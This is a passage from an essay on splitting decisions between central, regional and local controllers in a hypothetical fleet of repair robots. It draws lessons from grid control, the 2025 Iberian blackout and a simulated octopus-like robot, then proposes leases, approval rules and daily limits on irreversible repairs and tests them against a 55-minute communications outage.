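This division works because each layer is much slower than the one below it and can treat the faster layer's work as finished. Dall'Anese and colleagues explain that new equipment makes this separation harder to maintain. Batteries and solar plants can respond very quickly, and data centres can change their consumption just as suddenly. Some researchers would merge layers to use that speed, but a faster controller is safe only if its designers account for physical effects that a slower one could ignore. The same problem would arise in the repair fleet if a regional controller reassigned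 machines every second while they were still reacting to its last instruction.

### When local protection spreads a failure

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The causes included oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how operators regulated voltage, according to an expert panel's final report published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026). Voltages rose fast, and generators disconnected one after another.

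Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives part of the timeline from the panel's earlier report. Between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18, wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, removing at least 930 megawatts of generation. Overvoltage protection caused some of these disconnections, but the panel did not yet know the cause of most. By 12:33:19, the peninsula had lost synchronization with the rest of the European grid. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this corrects a shortage of power, and the problem was too much voltage. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* mentions that some rooftop solar units also switched themselves off to protect their electronics.

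A device that disconnects at high voltage may protect itself but make matters worse for the devices still connected. The last stage took about four seconds, which was too fast for central approval to help, so the people at the centre have to act earlier, by choosing local settings that work in combination and testing them together. In the repair fleet, each machine should decide on its own emergency stops, but the centre should check what happens if one tremor stops all 200 machines in a region at once.

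### A simulation in which central control was more robust

Gagliardi and Seminara (2025), in *Learning to crawl*, found that distributed control was less robust than centralized control in a simulated robot inspired by the octopus, although people often assume the reverse because a distributed system has no single point of failure. The robot is a row of suckers joined by springs. A fixed wave of stretching and squeezing runs through the springs from tail to head, and the robot moves only if its suckers grip the ground at the right moments. Each sucker can either grip or let go, based only on information about whether each spring is compressed or stretched.

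The robot learned by trial and error, with its forward speed as the reward. In the distributed version, each sucker learned for itself from the one or two springs next to it. In the central version, one controller received the state of every spring and commanded every sucker. A third version had several control centres, each with its own group of suckers. These are the results for 12 suckers:

| | Each sucker decides | Two control centres | One control centre |
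|---|---|---|---|
| Values each controller has to learn | At most 8 | About 2,000 | About 8 million |
| Speed | Baseline | Almost as fast as one centre | About 17% faster |
| Speed lost when one random sucker fails at each step | About 20% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Speed lost when the head sucker keeps failing | About 60% | Under 20% | Between the other two |

When all the suckers in the distributed version had to share one set of rules, the central version's lead grew to about 30%. Central control also worked better when suckers were broken, because it based each sucker's action on the whole body, so a single fault disrupted the pattern less. It also found many ways of crawling that were almost as good as the best.

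Each additional sucker quadruples the number of values a single centre has to learn, and training failed beyond 15 suckers. Several smaller centres were nearly as fast and robust as the single centre with a fraction of the learning, which gives some support for regional control.

The study does not cover losing the link to the central controller. Gagliardi and Seminara assumed that responses were instantaneous, and they broke only suckers, never a controller or its connections. A central controller can work around one bad sucker, but if its link to the suckers fails, it can't command any of them. Suckers that grip at random produce no movement on average, so a centrally controlled robot would probably stay where it was, while the distributed version would keep crawling.

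Even if the central version stood still during every outage, it would cover more ground than the distributed one as long as its link worked more than 1 ÷ 1.17 = 85% of the time. Many real links are more reliable than that, but average speed is the wrong measure for a machine that must not stop in the middle of a job. The suckers in the distributed version also could not exchange messages, whereas machines in an isolated region usually can. The study is good evidence that a controller with a wider view can make up for broken parts, but it is very little help in deciding how to prepare for a broken link.

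### An allocation for the repair fleet

The fleet can combine the arrangements by assigning each type of decision separately. The time limits here run from the last heartbeat and are based on the earlier comparison of the harm of continuing with the harm of stopping.

| Decision | Who decides | Oldest central rules allowed | Agreement needed | Lease | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The machine, or anyone who can reach it | Any age | None | None, because this power never expires | Use the safe stopping routine for the job |
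| Routine repair | The region assigns it and the machine chooses the steps | 2½ hours | None | 2½ hours | Finish the job, then wait somewhere safe |
| Irreversible repair | The region, or a person at the centre for cables on the reserved list | 3 minutes | Approval for reserved cables only | 3 minutes | Finish a cut already begun and start no more |
| Rule change | The centre, though a region may add a temporary ban | Must be current | One office to tighten a rule, two to loosen it | None, because the centre does not lend this power | Keep the last rules until the leases end |
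| Shared limit of 30 irreversible repairs a day | The centre divides it and each region spends its own share | The day's division | Both regions, for a transfer | Until midnight | Spend only the region's own share |

For repairs, the lease enforces the limit on staleness, so the two columns match, though in practice each lease has to be a few seconds shorter than the limit.

A region can add a ban because its machines may detect a danger before the centre does, and a mistaken ban usually results in only some lost work. It cannot lift one, since the centre may have had reasons the region doesn't know. The reserved list should include every cable that another region relies on, such as the hospital's main and backup supplies.

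### Fifty-five minutes with this allocation

Suppose the far region loses its links to the centre and to the other regions at 14:00, just after a heartbeat. It has used 2 of its 10 irreversible repairs for the day, the middle region has used 5, and the near region has used all 10.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The links fail. The far region's 200 machines carry on. |
| 14:01 | A person walks up to a drill, and the machine stops it using its own sensors. |
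| 14:02 | A machine starts to cut a cable, the region's third irreversible repair of the day. |
| 14:03 | The lease for irreversible repairs ends. The machine finishes its cut, and no other machine starts one. |
| 14:12 | The centre bans work on the mislabelled valves. The near and middle regions comply at once, but the far region does not receive the ban. |
| 14:20 | The near region needs two more irreversible repairs. It cannot reach the far region, so it gets them from the middle region's share. |
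| 14:30 | Machines in the far region find a third valve that does not match its label. The region stops all work on that type and gives the machines other jobs. |
| 14:35 | A repair in the far region requires cutting a cable on the reserved list. Nobody can approve it, so the machine waits. |
| 14:55 | The links return. The far region receives the ban before it uploads its records, and it starts no new cuts until a supervisor has read its summary. |

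The effect on each type of decision is as follows.

| Decision | What continues | What stops | What people at the centre cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops by the machines and by people on the spot | Stops ordered from the centre | Harm that the machines' sensors miss |
| Routine repair | Almost all of it, about 660,000 steps | Valve work, from 14:30 | Any of those steps |
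| Irreversible repair | The cut begun at 14:02 | New cuts after 14:03, and the reserved cut | Up to 8 cuts in the first three minutes |
| Rule change | Changes in the near and middle regions | Changes to the far region's rules | 18 minutes of work on banned valves |
| Shared limit | Transfers between the near and middle regions | Transfers to or from the far region | The far region's use of its own share before 14:03 |

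If 10 machines were working on the valves at any time, they took 10,800 steps under a permission the centre had already withdrawn. Without the region's own test for wrong labels, they would have taken 25,800.

The lease limits when irreversible repairs can begin, and the daily share limits how many can begin. If the region's machines enforce both limits, supervisors know without any message from the region that no cuts will begin after 14:03 and that at most eight began earlier.

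With purely central control, the far region's machines would have stopped at 14:00. That would have prevented all the work on banned valves and the cut at 14:02, but the machines would have lost about 660,000 steps, and any machine holding an open pipe would still have needed a local controller to close it. With purely local control and no leases or shares, the machines would have lost no time, but nothing would have limited the number of cables they cut.

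A cautious owner could require central approval for every irreversible repair. At one minute per approval, 30 repairs a day would take supervisors only half an hour, and the change would have prevented one cut in this outage. This seems better than the three-minute lease unless some cuts are urgent, as when a damaged cable may start a fire. Supervisors could list the urgent cases in advance and let regional controllers decide only those.

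The allocation also has to work when a controller fails but the links still work. If the centre goes down, no region receives heartbeats. All cutting ends within three minutes, but 600 machines can continue routine work for two and a half hours, or 5.4 million steps in total. The owners may therefore want a second office that can send heartbeats and bans. If only the far region's controller fails, the centre can assign jobs directly to the 200 machines there. Most jobs last about an hour, so a delay of 600 milliseconds hardly matters. The machines must then reject orders from the old controller if it restarts, to prevent a split brain, in which two controllers give orders at once.
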